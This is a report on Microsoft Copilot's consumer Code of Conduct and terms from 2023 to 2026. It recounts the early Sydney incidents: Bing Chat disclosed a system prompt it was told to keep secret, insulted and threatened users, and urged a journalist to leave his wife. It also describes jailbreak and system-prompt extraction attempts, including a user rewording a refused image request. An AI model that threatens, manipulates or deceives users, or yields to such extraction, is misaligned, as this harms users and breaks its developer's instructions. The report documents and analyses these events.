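# Microsoft Copilot's Consumer Code of Conduct and Terms of Use, from Bing Chat Onward

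## The product, the Sydney incidents and the documents that bind users

Microsoft Copilot is a chatbot that answers questions, drafts text and makes images. Microsoft launched it on February 7, 2023 as Bing Chat, a feature of its Bing search engine, and renamed it Copilot that November. Anyone who uses it with a personal account, or without signing in, accepts a contract with Microsoft. The contract has had several titles, and this report calls every version "the Copilot terms". It includes a Code of Conduct, which sets rules for users rather than for the chatbot. The Code forbids uses such as harassment, fraud and "jailbreaking" (wording prompts so that a chatbot produces what its safeguards should prevent).

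In its first days, Bing Chat insulted some users, and in one published conversation it declared its love for a journalist. Microsoft has since revised the Copilot terms several times and keeps an archive of the old versions, so readers can check whether those early incidents affected the rules.

### One chatbot, several names

Bing Chat ran on a language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and drew on Bing's search results. Microsoft admitted people from a waitlist until May 4, 2023, when it opened the service to anyone with a Microsoft account. On November 15, 2023, at its Ignite conference, it renamed both Bing Chat and the business version, Bing Chat Enterprise, to Copilot. By then it was also selling Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for companies that works inside Word, Excel and Outlook with an organization's own files. For nearly three years, Microsoft offered two products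 with almost the same name under different contracts. "Consumer Copilot" means the one people use with a personal account or no account.

In August 2026 Microsoft began merging the two apps. Bishop's *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps* (2026) reported a gradual transition ahead of a "super app", a plan also described in Herrera's *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* (2026). The mobile and web versions came first, in mid-August, and the Windows and Mac versions were to follow in mid-September, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Merges Copilot Apps as Features Disappear Starting Aug. 18* (2026). Microsoft also removed several consumer features, namely group chats, podcasts, the report-writing tool Deep Research and, as Bishop noted, Mico, an animated character in the voice mode.

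The merger combined the apps but kept personal accounts separate from work and school accounts. On its support page about the change, Microsoft says users can sign in with either type of account, or both, and switch between them, but that data does not move between the accounts. An employer's security and compliance controls still apply to work accounts. People who had used consumer Copilot keep their chats and images, and their Copilot files move to OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage.

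### The Sydney incidents

On February 8, 2023, within a day of Bing Chat's launch, Stanford University student Kevin Liu got the chatbot to print its system prompt and posted it on Twitter. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a chatbot's developer places ahead of every conversation and that users don't normally see. Bing Chat's included its internal code name, Sydney, and an instruction to keep that name secret. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained nearly the same instructions using a different method. On February 14, Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the instructions were genuine and described them as part of an evolving set of controls. It later explained that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

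Meanwhile, users were posting conversations that had gone wrong without any such effort. When one person asked where to see the new *Avatar* film, Bing Chat insisted that the year was still 2022 and the film was not yet out. After the user corrected it, it made accusations and demanded an apology. When von Hagen asked the chatbot what it knew about him, it found his posts about its instructions, called him a threat and said its own rules mattered more than not harming him.

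The most famous exchange took place on the evening of February 14, when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, talked with Bing Chat for about two hours. The newspaper published the full transcript on February 16. Roose had steered the conversation away from search and toward the chatbot's supposed hidden wishes. Its replies then described fantasies of hacking and spreading misinformation, used the name Sydney, professed love for Roose and repeatedly urged him to leave his wife. "Sydney" has since been the common name for this hostile or emotional persona.

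A code of conduct for users is more relevant to some of these incidents than to others. Microsoft could have written a rule against what Liu did, since he deliberately tried to get around an instruction. No rule for users would have helped the person who wanted to see a film. Roose's case falls between the two. He pushed the chatbot on purpose, but asking a chatbot odd questions about itself is hardly misuse, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told him that such conversations were part of the learning process.

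In a blog post on February 15, Microsoft attributed the problem to long conversations, writing that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing Chat repetitive or provoke replies outside its intended tone. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so strange exchanges can lead to stranger ones. On February 17 Microsoft therefore capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day, with each turn consisting of a user's message and the reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier exchange from the model's context. Microsoft argued that the cap would inconvenience few people, because the great majority found their answer within five turns and only about 1 percent of conversations had more than 50 messages.

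After many users complained, Microsoft raised the caps on February 21 to six turns per session and 60 per day.

| Date (2023) | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| Early June | 30 | 300 |

By June both limits were six times their original level. Microsoft had also let users set the tone by choosing among three conversation styles, from "precise" to "creative". These product changes took effect without users having to agree to anything, and much faster than Microsoft usually changes its contracts.

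### How the documents fit together

Those contracts are layered, and a person who opens Copilot accepts every layer. The "Microsoft Copilot Terms of Use" that took effect on October 24, 2025 (Microsoft, 2025; "the October 2025 terms") give the clearest account of how they fit together. The Copilot terms, which include the Code of Conduct, are the top layer. The Microsoft Services Agreement, the general contract for Microsoft's consumer products, is the layer below and has its own, shorter code of conduct. Someone who makes images with Copilot also accepts the Image Creator Terms, and someone who uses Gaming Copilot on Xbox must follow the Xbox Community Standards.

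Since the launch, the Copilot terms have prevailed wherever they conflict with any of these other agreements. The Microsoft Privacy Statement, which describes how the company collects and uses personal data, also applies. The October 2025 terms list it after the sentence on conflicts, so it is not obvious that the sentence covers it.

Microsoft took longer to settle how the two codes of conduct relate. The early texts incorporated the Services Agreement "by reference", which made it part of them without reprinting it. This brought in the agreement's general code too, but the texts did not explain how the two lists related. Microsoft now presents the Copilot list as the general code "as applied to Copilot", so the seven rules in the October 2025 terms are formally an explanation of the shorter code in the Services Agreement.

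Much of what binds Copilot users is outside the Copilot terms. For people in the United States, section 15 of the Services Agreement requires binding arbitration of disputes, and the Copilot terms only point to that section. Microsoft can change such rules without revising the Copilot terms, and it has just done so. A revision of the Services Agreement that Microsoft (2026) published on July 30, 2026, effective September 30, replaced the American Arbitration Association with JAMS as the provider for arbitrations that begin after that date. The previous year's revision had added usage restrictions to the agreement's section on AI services.

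### Which rules go with which account

At launch, users needed a Microsoft account and membership of Microsoft Rewards, the company's loyalty program. Microsoft reserved the option of dropping both requirements and has since done so. Under the October 2025 terms, people can use Copilot without logging in or with an account from another company, but they still accept the Services Agreement by using it. The minimum age is usually 13, but it is 18 in some countries.

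Work and school accounts fall under other contracts, as they did before the apps merged. An older set of conditions for the Windows version, Microsoft's *COPILOT IN WINDOWS (PREVIEW) SUPPLEMENTAL TERMS*, shows how finely Microsoft once divided the matter. The same Copilot button in Windows could open any of three services:

- ordinary Copilot, under the Copilot terms;
- Copilot with "commercial data protection", under separate terms of use;
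- Copilot for Microsoft 365, under the Product Terms, which belong to Microsoft's business licensing.

For the second and third, the choice lay with the user's employer.

The October 2025 terms define their scope mostly by product. They cover the standalone Copilot apps, the Copilot websites, and conversations with Copilot through other Microsoft or third-party apps. They exclude "Microsoft 365 Copilot apps or services" unless the specific app or service adopts them. This test worked while consumer Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot were separate apps, but since August 2026 one app has served both groups of users, which makes the test much harder to apply. In its support article for home users of the new app, Microsoft instead determines which terms apply by account type. It states that the Services Agreement and the Copilot Terms of Use govern Copilot for anyone who signs in with a personal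 Microsoft account, and it sends people with work or school accounts to a different page.

The September 2026 revision of the Services Agreement is consistent with the same change. Microsoft renamed the agreement's "Copilot" section and clarified which versions of Copilot the agreement covers, but its summary of the revision gives neither the new name nor the list of versions. The Copilot terms and their Code of Conduct usually apply to people using a personal account, while the organization's agreement with Microsoft applies to those using an account from an employer or school. It is less clear which terms apply to Copilot inside Word or Excel on a home subscription, since Microsoft licenses those programs separately and has a separate privacy article for Copilot in them.

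### A second "code of conduct"

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which has a similar name to the Code of Conduct in the Copilot terms but a different subject. The consultation notice, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), presents it as a code for "MAI models", the models that Microsoft develops in-house, and Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, described its contents as boundaries on how those models behave. The draft runs to 37 pages, centers on keeping humans in control of very capable AI, and is to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Users cannot break this code or lose a Copilot account under it. Its scope also differs from Copilot's, because users of the merged app can choose among several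 leading AI models. The draft does address the model's own conduct, a problem that the Sydney conversations raised and the Copilot terms barely cover.

### The six archived texts and their dates

Microsoft's archive of past Copilot terms is titled *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, after the oldest text, which appears first. A copy from June 24, 2026 contains six texts. Only the last has a firm date. The first five are undated in the archive, but their order is clear, and the features they mention narrow down when Microsoft wrote them.

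The launch terms describe the waitlist as still to come, which puts them at or near the opening in February 2023. The second Bing terms keep the waitlist passage but add rules on facial identification and biometric data. Those rules would fit July 2023, when Microsoft let users upload pictures to Bing Chat, although the company may have added them earlier. The first Copilot terms date from January 2024 or later, because they have a section on Copilot Pro, a paid subscription that Microsoft introduced that month. They also regulate custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users could tailor with their own instructions. Microsoft closed its tool for building these in July 2024, and the second Copilot terms no longer mention them. The third Copilot terms are the hardest to date, but they came after the second and before October 2025.

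| Text | Date | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Launch terms | About February 2023 (approximate) | Written for the waitlist; require a Microsoft account and Rewards membership |
| Second Bing terms | About mid-2023 (approximate) | Add rules on facial identification and biometric data |
| First Copilot terms | Early 2024 (approximate) | First under the Copilot name; rules for plugins and custom GPTs; first ban on jailbreaking |
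| Second Copilot terms | About mid-2024 (approximate) | Drop the custom GPT rules; warn that humans may review what users enter |
| Third Copilot terms | Between mid-2024 and October 2025 (approximate) | Tie the Code of Conduct to the one in the Services Agreement; describe the blocking of prompts |
| October 2025 terms | Effective October 24, 2025 | Full rewrite in plainer language; new terms for shopping and for tasks that Copilot carries out |

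There is a gap between the second and third rows. Bing Chat became Copilot in November 2023, but the oldest archived text under the new name dates from January 2024 or later. Either the Bing terms stayed in force for some weeks after the name change, or the archive is missing a version.

The October 2025 terms have probably been replaced too. An earlier copy of Microsoft's archive, *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, dated May 14, 2026, holds only the first five texts. If Microsoft archives a text when a new one replaces it, the October 2025 terms were replaced between mid-May and late June 2026. These dates are rough because the two copies come from different country versions of the site, which Microsoft may not update on the same day. *Microsoft’s Copilot Terms Call It ‘Entertainment,’ Company Vows Update*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that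 Microsoft called the clause describing Copilot as being for entertainment a leftover from the Bing days and promised to revise it. The wording of any successor has not been found, so the October 2025 terms are the latest version read for this report.

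## What users may not do, and how each rule changed

The Code of Conduct had six rules in the launch terms and has seven in the October 2025 terms. The seventh came from splitting an existing rule in two, so every subject on the current list was there from the start, but the rules have become more detailed. Among the versions Microsoft archives, most of the added detail first appears in the second Bing terms of about mid-2023, the first Copilot terms of early 2024 and the October 2025 terms. The second Copilot terms repeated the Code word for word, and the third changed little more than the Code's introduction.

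Microsoft has rarely explained these changes. In its summary of the October 2025 revision, Microsoft wrote only that it had revised the Code to "clarify how you can and can't use Copilot". The same terms list general reasons for updates, such as new features, changing laws and safety problems. Any link between a particular addition and a law, feature or incident is therefore an inference from timing and wording, unless Microsoft stated it.

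### Harm to oneself and others

At launch, users agreed not to do anything harmful to themselves, the service or other people. The explanation that followed dealt only with other people, forbidding content that someone could use to harass, bully, abuse, threaten or intimidate individuals, or to harm "individuals, organizations, or society" in some other way. In October 2025 Microsoft shortened that last phrase to "others" and added a ban on helping to exploit people because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

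The new ban almost certainly comes from the EU's 2024 AI Act. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the Act has prohibited exploiting people's vulnerabilities on the same grounds, but only if the practice distorts someone's behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Microsoft left out both conditions, so its rule is stricter than the law.

### Harm to the service

The launch terms listed the service among the things users must not harm but gave no examples. Microsoft made the ban on harming the service a separate rule in the first Copilot terms. It covers scraping (using software to collect content in bulk), technical attacks and "excess usage", along with "prompt-based manipulation", "jailbreaking" and "other off-platform abuses".

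Microsoft does not define jailbreaking, "prompt-based manipulation" or "excess usage." Jailbreaking has a fairly settled meaning, but "prompt-based manipulation" could be broader and cover, for example, the method Kevin Liu used to extract Bing Chat's hidden instructions, even though it produced nothing dangerous. Microsoft gives no number for "excess usage," so heavy users cannot know the limit in advance.

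The October 2025 terms reword the rule as a ban on damaging Microsoft's ability to provide Copilot and drop the puzzling words "off-platform". They also repeat the ban on bots and scrapers in the basic conditions of use, next to a sentence that limits Copilot to personal use.

### Privacy

The privacy rule has grown more than any other. The launch terms forbade content that could violate other people's privacy, including "doxing", the publication of someone's private information. In the archived text, the whole deception rule appears by mistake inside the privacy rule, then again in its proper place.

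In the second Bing terms, Microsoft replaced the stray sentences with the first real additions to the rules. Users could no longer try to identify people by their faces or use the service to verify identities. They also could not enter photographs or recordings made without a person's consent to have the service process biometric data, which are body measurements, such as the shape of a face, that identify an individual.

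The rule has two possible explanations, and both may be true. One is that Microsoft let users upload pictures in July 2023, which made face recognition practical. The other is a 2008 Illinois law that allows people to sue companies that collect their "biometric identifiers" or "biometric information" without consent. Microsoft's rule uses both phrases and makes the user responsible for having that consent.

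The first Copilot terms added a ban on collecting or processing sensitive personal data. They also extended the consent rule to content of any kind, for biometric processing "or for any other purpose". The third Copilot terms added the word "capture", probably because Copilot was gaining features that used a phone's camera. By October 2025 the rule forbade sharing or capturing images, audio or other content that includes people who have not consented. Read literally, the rule covers a holiday photograph with strangers in the background, though Microsoft is very unlikely to intend that.

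The October 2025 terms also forbid using Copilot to infer sensitive information about others, and this rule shows the influence of the EU's AI Act most clearly. Microsoft's examples are race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. They follow the order in Article 5 of the Act, whereas the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which protects similar categories, lists religion before trade unions. The Act prohibits systems that infer these traits from biometric data, but the Copilot rule covers inferences from any evidence. Pasting in a colleague's posts and asking how the colleague votes would break it.

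### Deception

The launch terms banned content that "could mislead or deceive others", with disinformation, fraud and deceptive impersonation as examples. Microsoft kept this wording through the first five texts. The October 2025 version still bans disinformation and helping to deceive people, but on impersonation and fraud it refers to content that "will be used" for either. The change from "could" to "will" narrows the rule, since a parody news story could fool somebody even if its author didn't intend it to. Microsoft presented the rewrite as a clarification, so it may not have meant to permit anything new.

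### Other people's rights

This rule originally covered legal rights "including intellectual property rights". The first Copilot terms added publicity rights, which let people control the commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. The same terms introduced rules for custom GPTs that required creators to respect copyright, trademark and publicity rights. The two additions are probably related, since a chatbot that imitates a celebrity could easily infringe publicity rights. When Microsoft dropped custom GPTs a few months later, it kept publicity rights in the Code. Microsoft had already mentioned these rights in the launch terms, where it declined to guarantee that the chatbot's output would respect them.

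### Inappropriate content

From the beginning, Microsoft has banned adult content, violence and gore, hateful content, terrorist and extremist material, the glorification of violence, child sexual abuse material, and anything "otherwise disturbing or offensive". The same sentence covers material that is a serious crime to possess and material that merely upsets someone. A novelist who asks for a gory murder scene breaks the rule on a literal reading.

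The list stayed the same until October 2025, when Microsoft added bans on deepfakes made without permission and on glorifying suicide. Microsoft's content policy for its image generator has a broader rule on suicide, banning output that praises, encourages or gives instruction in self-injury or suicide. That policy uses the generator's old Bing name, so its wording is probably older than the Copilot Code's.

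The deepfake rule applies to creating or editing "images, voice, or video of other people", and permission is the only test. Earlier texts could cover a fake video under the rules on impersonation or publicity rights, but those depended on deception or on a legal right. Now even a joke picture of a friend, openly labeled as AI-made, requires the friend's agreement. The product had also changed since launch, when the terms described prompts as text. The October 2025 terms define prompts to include audio, images and video. In May 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. That law may have prompted Microsoft to act, although its rule covers far more than intimate images.

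### Illegal acts

The launch terms required users to comply with the law. The first Copilot terms added that users' activity on the service must not encourage, facilitate or promote illegal activity, which extended the rule to other people's offenses. The October 2025 terms keep both requirements in plainer words. Neither version specifies which law applies when, for example, a user asks about something that is legal in their country but criminal elsewhere.

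### The AI clauses of the Services Agreement

Several prohibitions that bind Copilot users are missing from the Copilot Code because Microsoft put them in the Services Agreement. It published the first of them on July 30, 2023, and they took effect on September 30, as reported in VentureBeat's *Microsoft changes services agreement to add restrictions for AI offerings*. The new section had five clauses. Three of them restrict users:

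- They may not use the AI services to discover "underlying components of the models, algorithms, and systems". The example is extracting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.
- They may not scrape data from the services without explicit permission.
- They may not use the services, or data from them, to create, train or improve another AI service, "directly or indirectly".

The other two concerned Microsoft's storage of what users type and users' responsibility for claims by third parties.

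The edition that took effect a year later had eight clauses (Microsoft, 2024). It extended the ban on probing to cover extracting parts of the AI services from a user's own device, presumably because Microsoft had begun to sell PCs that run models locally. It also forbade creating content in order to remove or alter "content credentials", the data attached to a file to record that AI made it. This ban supplements Copilot's deception rule, which doesn't mention hiding an image's origin.

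An undated British edition, Microsoft's *Your Privacy* (the title comes from its first section), prohibits using the services to create, train or improve "any AI technology", which is broader than the 2024 text's "any other AI service". The obvious target is a competitor that trains a model on Copilot's answers, but read literally, the British clause also prohibits a student from asking Copilot to debug the code of a small neural network.

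The same edition contains the nine "Usage Restrictions" that Microsoft added in 2025. Eight have a counterpart in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, including bans on subliminal manipulation, social scoring, predicting crime from personality traits alone and building face databases from scraped images. The ninth requires proper human oversight of decisions that seriously affect someone's job, finances or rights. Microsoft sometimes went beyond the Act, which bans inferring emotions from faces or voices only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Microsoft's restriction has no such limits, so a user who uploads a photograph and asks whether the person looks angry is breaking the contract.

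These restrictions strengthen the case that European law shaped the October 2025 Code. The Act's bans began to apply in February 2025, the revised Services Agreement took effect on September 30, and the Copilot terms, which contain two of the same ideas, followed on October 24. Microsoft also reuses legal language across products. Microsoft (2025) extended the Services Agreement's general code to AI services that act "autonomously or with varying levels of human intervention", and the same phrase appears in its *AI code of conduct* for business customers. Because Microsoft drafts this way, it will often change Copilot's rules for reasons unrelated to Copilot. Microsoft's summary of the September 2026 revision lists no change to the AI prohibitions.

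### Did Sydney change the rules?

The IBTimes UK news report *Microsoft Enhances Bing ChatGPT Privacy* describes the contract's September 2023 AI clauses as a response to users, including Kevin Liu, who had tricked the chatbot into revealing sensitive information. But it quotes no one at Microsoft and cites no document to support this.

The Copilot terms alone barely support this theory. When Microsoft revised them some months after the incidents, in the second Bing terms, the new rules were about faces and biometric data. A ban on jailbreaking first appears in the archive in early 2024, about a year after Liu's posts. But the archive holds only the Copilot terms, and two texts outside it had related rules earlier.

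The Services Agreement is the more important of these. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft updates Services Agreement to prevent reverse engineering and data scraping* reported that the updated agreement barred attempts to jailbreak AI services. The article must describe the 2023 edition, because it quotes the ban on probing models without the words about devices that Microsoft had added by 2024. The 2024 edition has the rule in full and treats jailbreaking as an example of circumventing restrictions on a service. Because the Bing terms incorporated the Services Agreement, the jailbreaking ban applied to Bing Chat users from September 30, 2023, even though the Bing Code of Conduct did not mention it.

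Separate supplemental terms applied to people who used Copilot through an employer or school. These terms, which Microsoft (2023) last updated on December 1, contain almost the same wording as the later consumer rule on harming the service. They include "prompt-based manipulation" but not "jailbreaking". Microsoft evidently took the consumer rule from its business terms, or wrote both from a common draft, and then added "jailbreaking" to the consumer version.

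| Date | Text | Rule on manipulating the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| About February 2023 | Launch terms | None beyond a general ban on harming the service |
| About mid-2023 | Second Bing terms | No change |
| September 30, 2023 | Services Agreement | Bans attempts to jailbreak AI systems |
| December 1, 2023 | Terms for work and school accounts | Bans "prompt-based manipulation" |
| Early 2024 | First Copilot terms | Bans both by name |

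Microsoft published a ban on jailbreaking less than six months after Liu's leak. The leak may have contributed, but the timing is weak evidence that it caused the ban. By the summer of 2023 people were jailbreaking every major chatbot, and any company revising its terms would have had reason to forbid it. The clauses Microsoft introduced with the ban, on scraping and on training rival models, protect a business asset and have no connection with Sydney. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft bans reverse engineering, data scraping of AI services* (2023) reported that Microsoft said it made the changes to protect its intellectual property and ensure responsible use.

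No rule in the Code addresses the hostile persona itself. Microsoft never forbade long or emotional conversations, role-play, or questions about the chatbot's feelings and secret wishes. The Code would probably allow Kevin Roose's conversation today, unless Microsoft stretched "prompt-based manipulation" to cover a journalist's leading questions.

### Why a code for users cannot fix the model

A contract can give users a reason to behave differently, but it can't prevent insults that no user provoked. To prevent those, the companies behind a chatbot have to change the product itself, for example its training or its hidden instructions. In its guide to how consumer Copilot works, Microsoft explains that a system message guides the system's behavior, and gives as an example an instruction not to create content that could cause physical, emotional or financial harm. Such an instruction applies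 directly to the model, but the model may not follow it. Bing Chat, for example, disclosed a name it had been instructed to keep secret.

The Code can still help when a user provokes the bad output. It may deter some people from trying, and it entitles Microsoft to cut off those who persist. For unprovoked failures, Microsoft only asks users in the October 2025 terms to report anything "wrong or inappropriate" from Copilot. This matters more as the product changes, because Microsoft also warns in those terms that Copilot may offer responses during a conversation without waiting for a prompt.

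### Harms the Code does not name

The Copilot Code does not mention weapons, malware or elections. A request for help with a bomb, a computer virus or a false notice about polling dates would instead break the general rules on harm, deception or illegality.

The Copilot code does not list malware, but the Services Agreement covers it. The 2023 edition, which Microsoft's *California Content Moderation Requirements of Internet Terms of Service Report* (2024) reproduces, forbids users to "try to generate or distribute malware", so even a failed attempt breaks the rule. The agreement's general code also names spam, phishing and the exploitation of children, while the Copilot list mentions children only in connection with sexual abuse material.

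Elections and weapons have no such backup. California required companies to report whether their terms defined certain kinds of content, and Microsoft answered that it had no policy expressly defining foreign political interference. The report concerned two other products, the messaging app GroupMe and the consumer version of Teams, but the general code it describes also binds Copilot users. The report also shows that Microsoft can be specific about weapons, because GroupMe's guidelines list instructions for making bombs as an example of encouraging terrorism.

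Microsoft loses little by leaving these harms out, since the general rules are broad enough to justify action against almost any dangerous request. The omission hurts users whose legitimate requests are close to prohibited ones. A chemistry student who wants to know how nerve agents work, or a campaign volunteer drafting a harsh but accurate attack on an opponent, cannot learn from the Code whether the request is allowed.

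## Enforcement, appeals and who bears the risk

Because the rules are so broad, a great deal depends on how Microsoft enforces them. In the October 2025 terms Microsoft gives itself four measures, from mildest to harshest:

1. It may block, restrict or remove a prompt or other content.
2. It may limit someone's use of Copilot, for example by switching off a feature.
3. It may suspend access to Copilot or revoke it permanently.
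4. It may do the same with "potentially all other Services", which include Outlook.com email, OneDrive and Xbox.

Microsoft does not have to take these steps in order, and the first can affect people who have done nothing wrong. Microsoft may block any prompt that "could lead Copilot to create a Response that violates these Terms", whatever the user intended. A history student who asks for a picture of a battlefield might have the prompt blocked. The third Copilot terms were slightly narrower and covered prompts "likely to lead" to forbidden material, under the heading "Content and Moderation". The four older texts in Microsoft's archive have the same heading but no moderation rules beneath it, so the earlier wording on blocking is unknown.

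Under the 2025 Services Agreement, Microsoft may use both automated systems and people to find violations. It also stores users' inputs to its AI services and the outputs to monitor for abuse. But it says it cannot monitor all of its services and does not try to.

The fourth measure, closing the person's Microsoft account, is much more serious than the others. The right to use the account ends immediately, and Microsoft deletes the person's data or disconnects it from them. The person may also forfeit memberships, purchased content and any account balance. Someone who loses an account over their use of Copilot could therefore lose years of email and photographs.

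### What the 2025 rewrite changed

Until October 2025, the Copilot terms had two clauses on suspension. One allowed suspension for "serious or repeated violations" of the Code of Conduct, and the other let Microsoft limit, suspend or end anyone's use "at any time without notice and for any reason". The October rewrite merged them. Microsoft may now act "in our sole discretion, at any time and without notice", and the terms list breaches, suspected fraud and closed accounts only as examples of possible reasons.

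Microsoft already had this power under the second of the old clauses, although the new wording sounds harsher. Microsoft did remove the phrase "serious or repeated", which never bound it but gave someone with a single small breach an argument to use in an appeal. It also dropped the third Copilot terms' description of permanent suspension as a measure for "severe cases".

### How an appeal works

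Users who believe Microsoft restricted their access by mistake can ask it to reconsider through an online form called Report a Concern. They must explain what Microsoft got wrong and why. Under the launch terms, users made this request through the service's own interface. Microsoft added the form in the second Bing terms, and since October 2025 it has been the only route Microsoft names in the Copilot terms.

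Those terms set no deadline for a reply and do not promise that a different person will review the case. They also do not require Microsoft to tell users which rule they broke. This may be the biggest obstacle, since it is hard to explain a mistake without knowing what the decision was. The terms do not commit Microsoft to publishing how many people it suspends or how many appeals succeed.

Users can appeal a restriction on their access, but probably not a single blocked prompt. The obvious remedy is to reword the prompt, although a user who does this many times may look like someone attempting a jailbreak.

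### An example: altered pictures of an acquaintance

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a woman from his gym and, without her consent, asks Copilot to show her in lingerie. Copilot refuses, and over the next hour he rewords the request a dozen times, once pretending it is a costume design for a film.

The most obvious rule against this is the ban on creating or editing images of other people without their permission. He might reply that he created nothing, because Copilot refused every time. The wording partly supports him, because in October 2025 Microsoft dropped earlier language about attempts. Several rules in the earlier texts told users not to "attempt to create or share" harmful content, and the third Copilot terms treated repeated attempts to produce prohibited content as abuse.

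In any case, he also broke the privacy rule, because uploading the photograph meant sharing an image of someone who had not consented. The film story looks like a jailbreak attempt, and the general code in Microsoft's Services Agreement covers attempts. If he wanted the pictures to humiliate her, he also broke the harassment rule.

Microsoft may block each request, remove the photograph, switch off image tools for the user, suspend them from Copilot or close their whole Microsoft account. Its staff may read the conversation while deciding what to do.

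On appeal, he would do best to dispute the facts, for instance by showing that the woman had agreed. Blaming someone else who used his account would help less, because the Services Agreement makes him responsible for all activity under it. He could hardly argue that the penalty was disproportionate, since the October 2025 terms set no scale of penalties. The older terms would not have helped him either, because a dozen attempts are "repeated". The change matters more to someone who loses access over one joke picture of a friend. Under the older terms, that person could have argued that the breach was neither serious nor repeated.

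The woman can report him through the same form, but the contract gives her no rights of her own. Microsoft states in the Services Agreement that, apart from the arbitration section, the agreement is only for the benefit of the user and Microsoft. If he had obtained the pictures and she had sued Microsoft over them, he would have had to cover Microsoft's losses, including lawyers' fees.

### Wrong answers and the $10 cap

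Every user agrees to indemnify Microsoft, which means covering its costs from claims "arising from or relating to your use of Copilot". This applies even to users who have followed every rule. Suppose someone asks Copilot about a local builder and posts the answer in good faith. If the answer is false and the builder sues Microsoft for defamation, the user has promised to pay Microsoft's costs. Microsoft warns that it cannot promise that Copilot's responses won't defame people or infringe their copyright, and it makes users solely responsible for any response they publish. The terms have required an indemnity since launch.

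Microsoft gives no warranty "of any kind" about Copilot, and the 2025 edition of the Services Agreement provides its services "as is", with the user bearing the entire risk. The agreement caps what users can recover at the fee for the month in which the loss occurred, or $10 if the service is free. Users can claim only direct damages, which excludes lost profits and other indirect losses, even if Microsoft knew they were possible. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes the same cap from the edition that took effect on September 30, 2026.

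The terms protect Microsoft more than the user. A person who loses $5,000 by following a wrong answer from the free version can claim at most $10 from Microsoft, while the indemnity that person gives Microsoft has no stated limit. Some cap is defensible, since few companies would answer questions for free if each answer exposed them to unlimited claims. The case for an open-ended indemnity is weaker, because Microsoft controls how Copilot works and can spread the cost of lawsuits over millions of users, while a single user can do neither. The Services Agreement acknowledges that local law may override parts of both clauses.

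Users also carry a privacy risk. Microsoft warns that people as well as machines may process what users enter, and it advises them not to share anything they wouldn't want reviewed. This makes users responsible for deciding what is too sensitive to enter, even when they turn to Copilot about their health or their marriage. Office Watch, a website about Microsoft's office software, overstated the clause when it summed it up as "Privacy – what privacy?", because the Microsoft Privacy Statement still limits what the company may do with the material.

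### Tasks and purchases

The October 2025 terms were the first to cover "Actions", the automated tasks that Copilot carries out at a user's request. They make the user "solely responsible for those Actions and any results or consequences". On a plain reading, if someone asks Copilot to book a hotel for Friday and it books Saturday, that person bears the loss.

Microsoft had used similar language about plugins, which connected the chatbot to other companies' apps and websites. Users were solely responsible for their dealings with plugins, and Microsoft told them to enable only those they knew and trusted. The rule made some sense for plugins because other companies had often built them, but it is harder to justify for Actions, where Microsoft's own software makes the mistake. Microsoft also tells users to check Copilot's information before they act on it, but when Copilot acts for them, they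 may have nothing to check until the task is finished.

When a user buys something through Copilot, an outside merchant sells and ships the goods, and Microsoft does not process the payment. Buyers have to take complaints about the product to the merchant and complaints about the payment to the bank, card issuer or wallet provider. The shopping section does not separately cover what happens if Copilot picks the wrong item. If it did so while carrying out an Action, the user would presumably bear that loss too.

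### Arbitration

People in the United States with a claim against Microsoft must usually go to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. Under the 2025 edition of the Services Agreement, they must first send a Notice of Dispute and allow 60 days for an informal settlement. They can instead sue in a local small claims court. Disputes over intellectual property rights are exempt from arbitration, and users cannot bring class actions.

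Arbitration need not cost users much. Microsoft's *Consumer Demand for Arbitration before the American Arbitration Association* (2026), the form for claims filed before September 30, 2026, requires a $225 fee, which Microsoft refunds if the claim is for less than $75,000. Under the 2025 agreement, Microsoft also pays the arbitrator for claims of that size if the user has followed the required steps. If the arbitrator then awards more than Microsoft's last written offer, Microsoft pays the award or $1,000, whichever is greater, plus reasonable lawyers' fees. A user of free Copilot with a $10 claim could receive $1,000, which gives Microsoft a reason to settle small claims early.

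These payments do not apply when 25 or more customers bring similar claims through the same or cooperating lawyers. Such claims proceed in batches of up to 50, and each batch must finish before the next can start. If one faulty feature harmed 10,000 people and none of them settled, their claims would take 200 batches.

The September 2026 revision made JAMS the arbitration provider for new cases. It also added a Microsoft-funded mediation session after each batch, which might settle the remaining claims sooner. The switch to JAMS applies only to "some agreements", according to Microsoft's *Arbitration forms and instructions*, which gives filing instructions for both providers. The 2025 agreement let users reject changes to the arbitration section and keep the previous version by mailing a signed notice within 30 days, but that period ended by October 30.

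A suspended user could also go to arbitration, because the agreement defines disputes to include disagreements about a Microsoft account. The arbitrator can order a remedy for that one user. But the user would have to show that Microsoft broke the contract or the law, which is difficult when the contract lets Microsoft suspend people at its sole discretion.

### "For entertainment purposes only"

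A short sentence about entertainment has drawn more public attention than any of these clauses. From the launch terms through the third Copilot terms, Microsoft described the service as being "for entertainment purposes" and told people not to use it "for advice of any kind". In October 2025 it tightened the description to "for entertainment purposes only" but relaxed the warning to cover only "important advice". Asking Copilot which laptop to buy went against the old warning but probably doesn't go against the new one.

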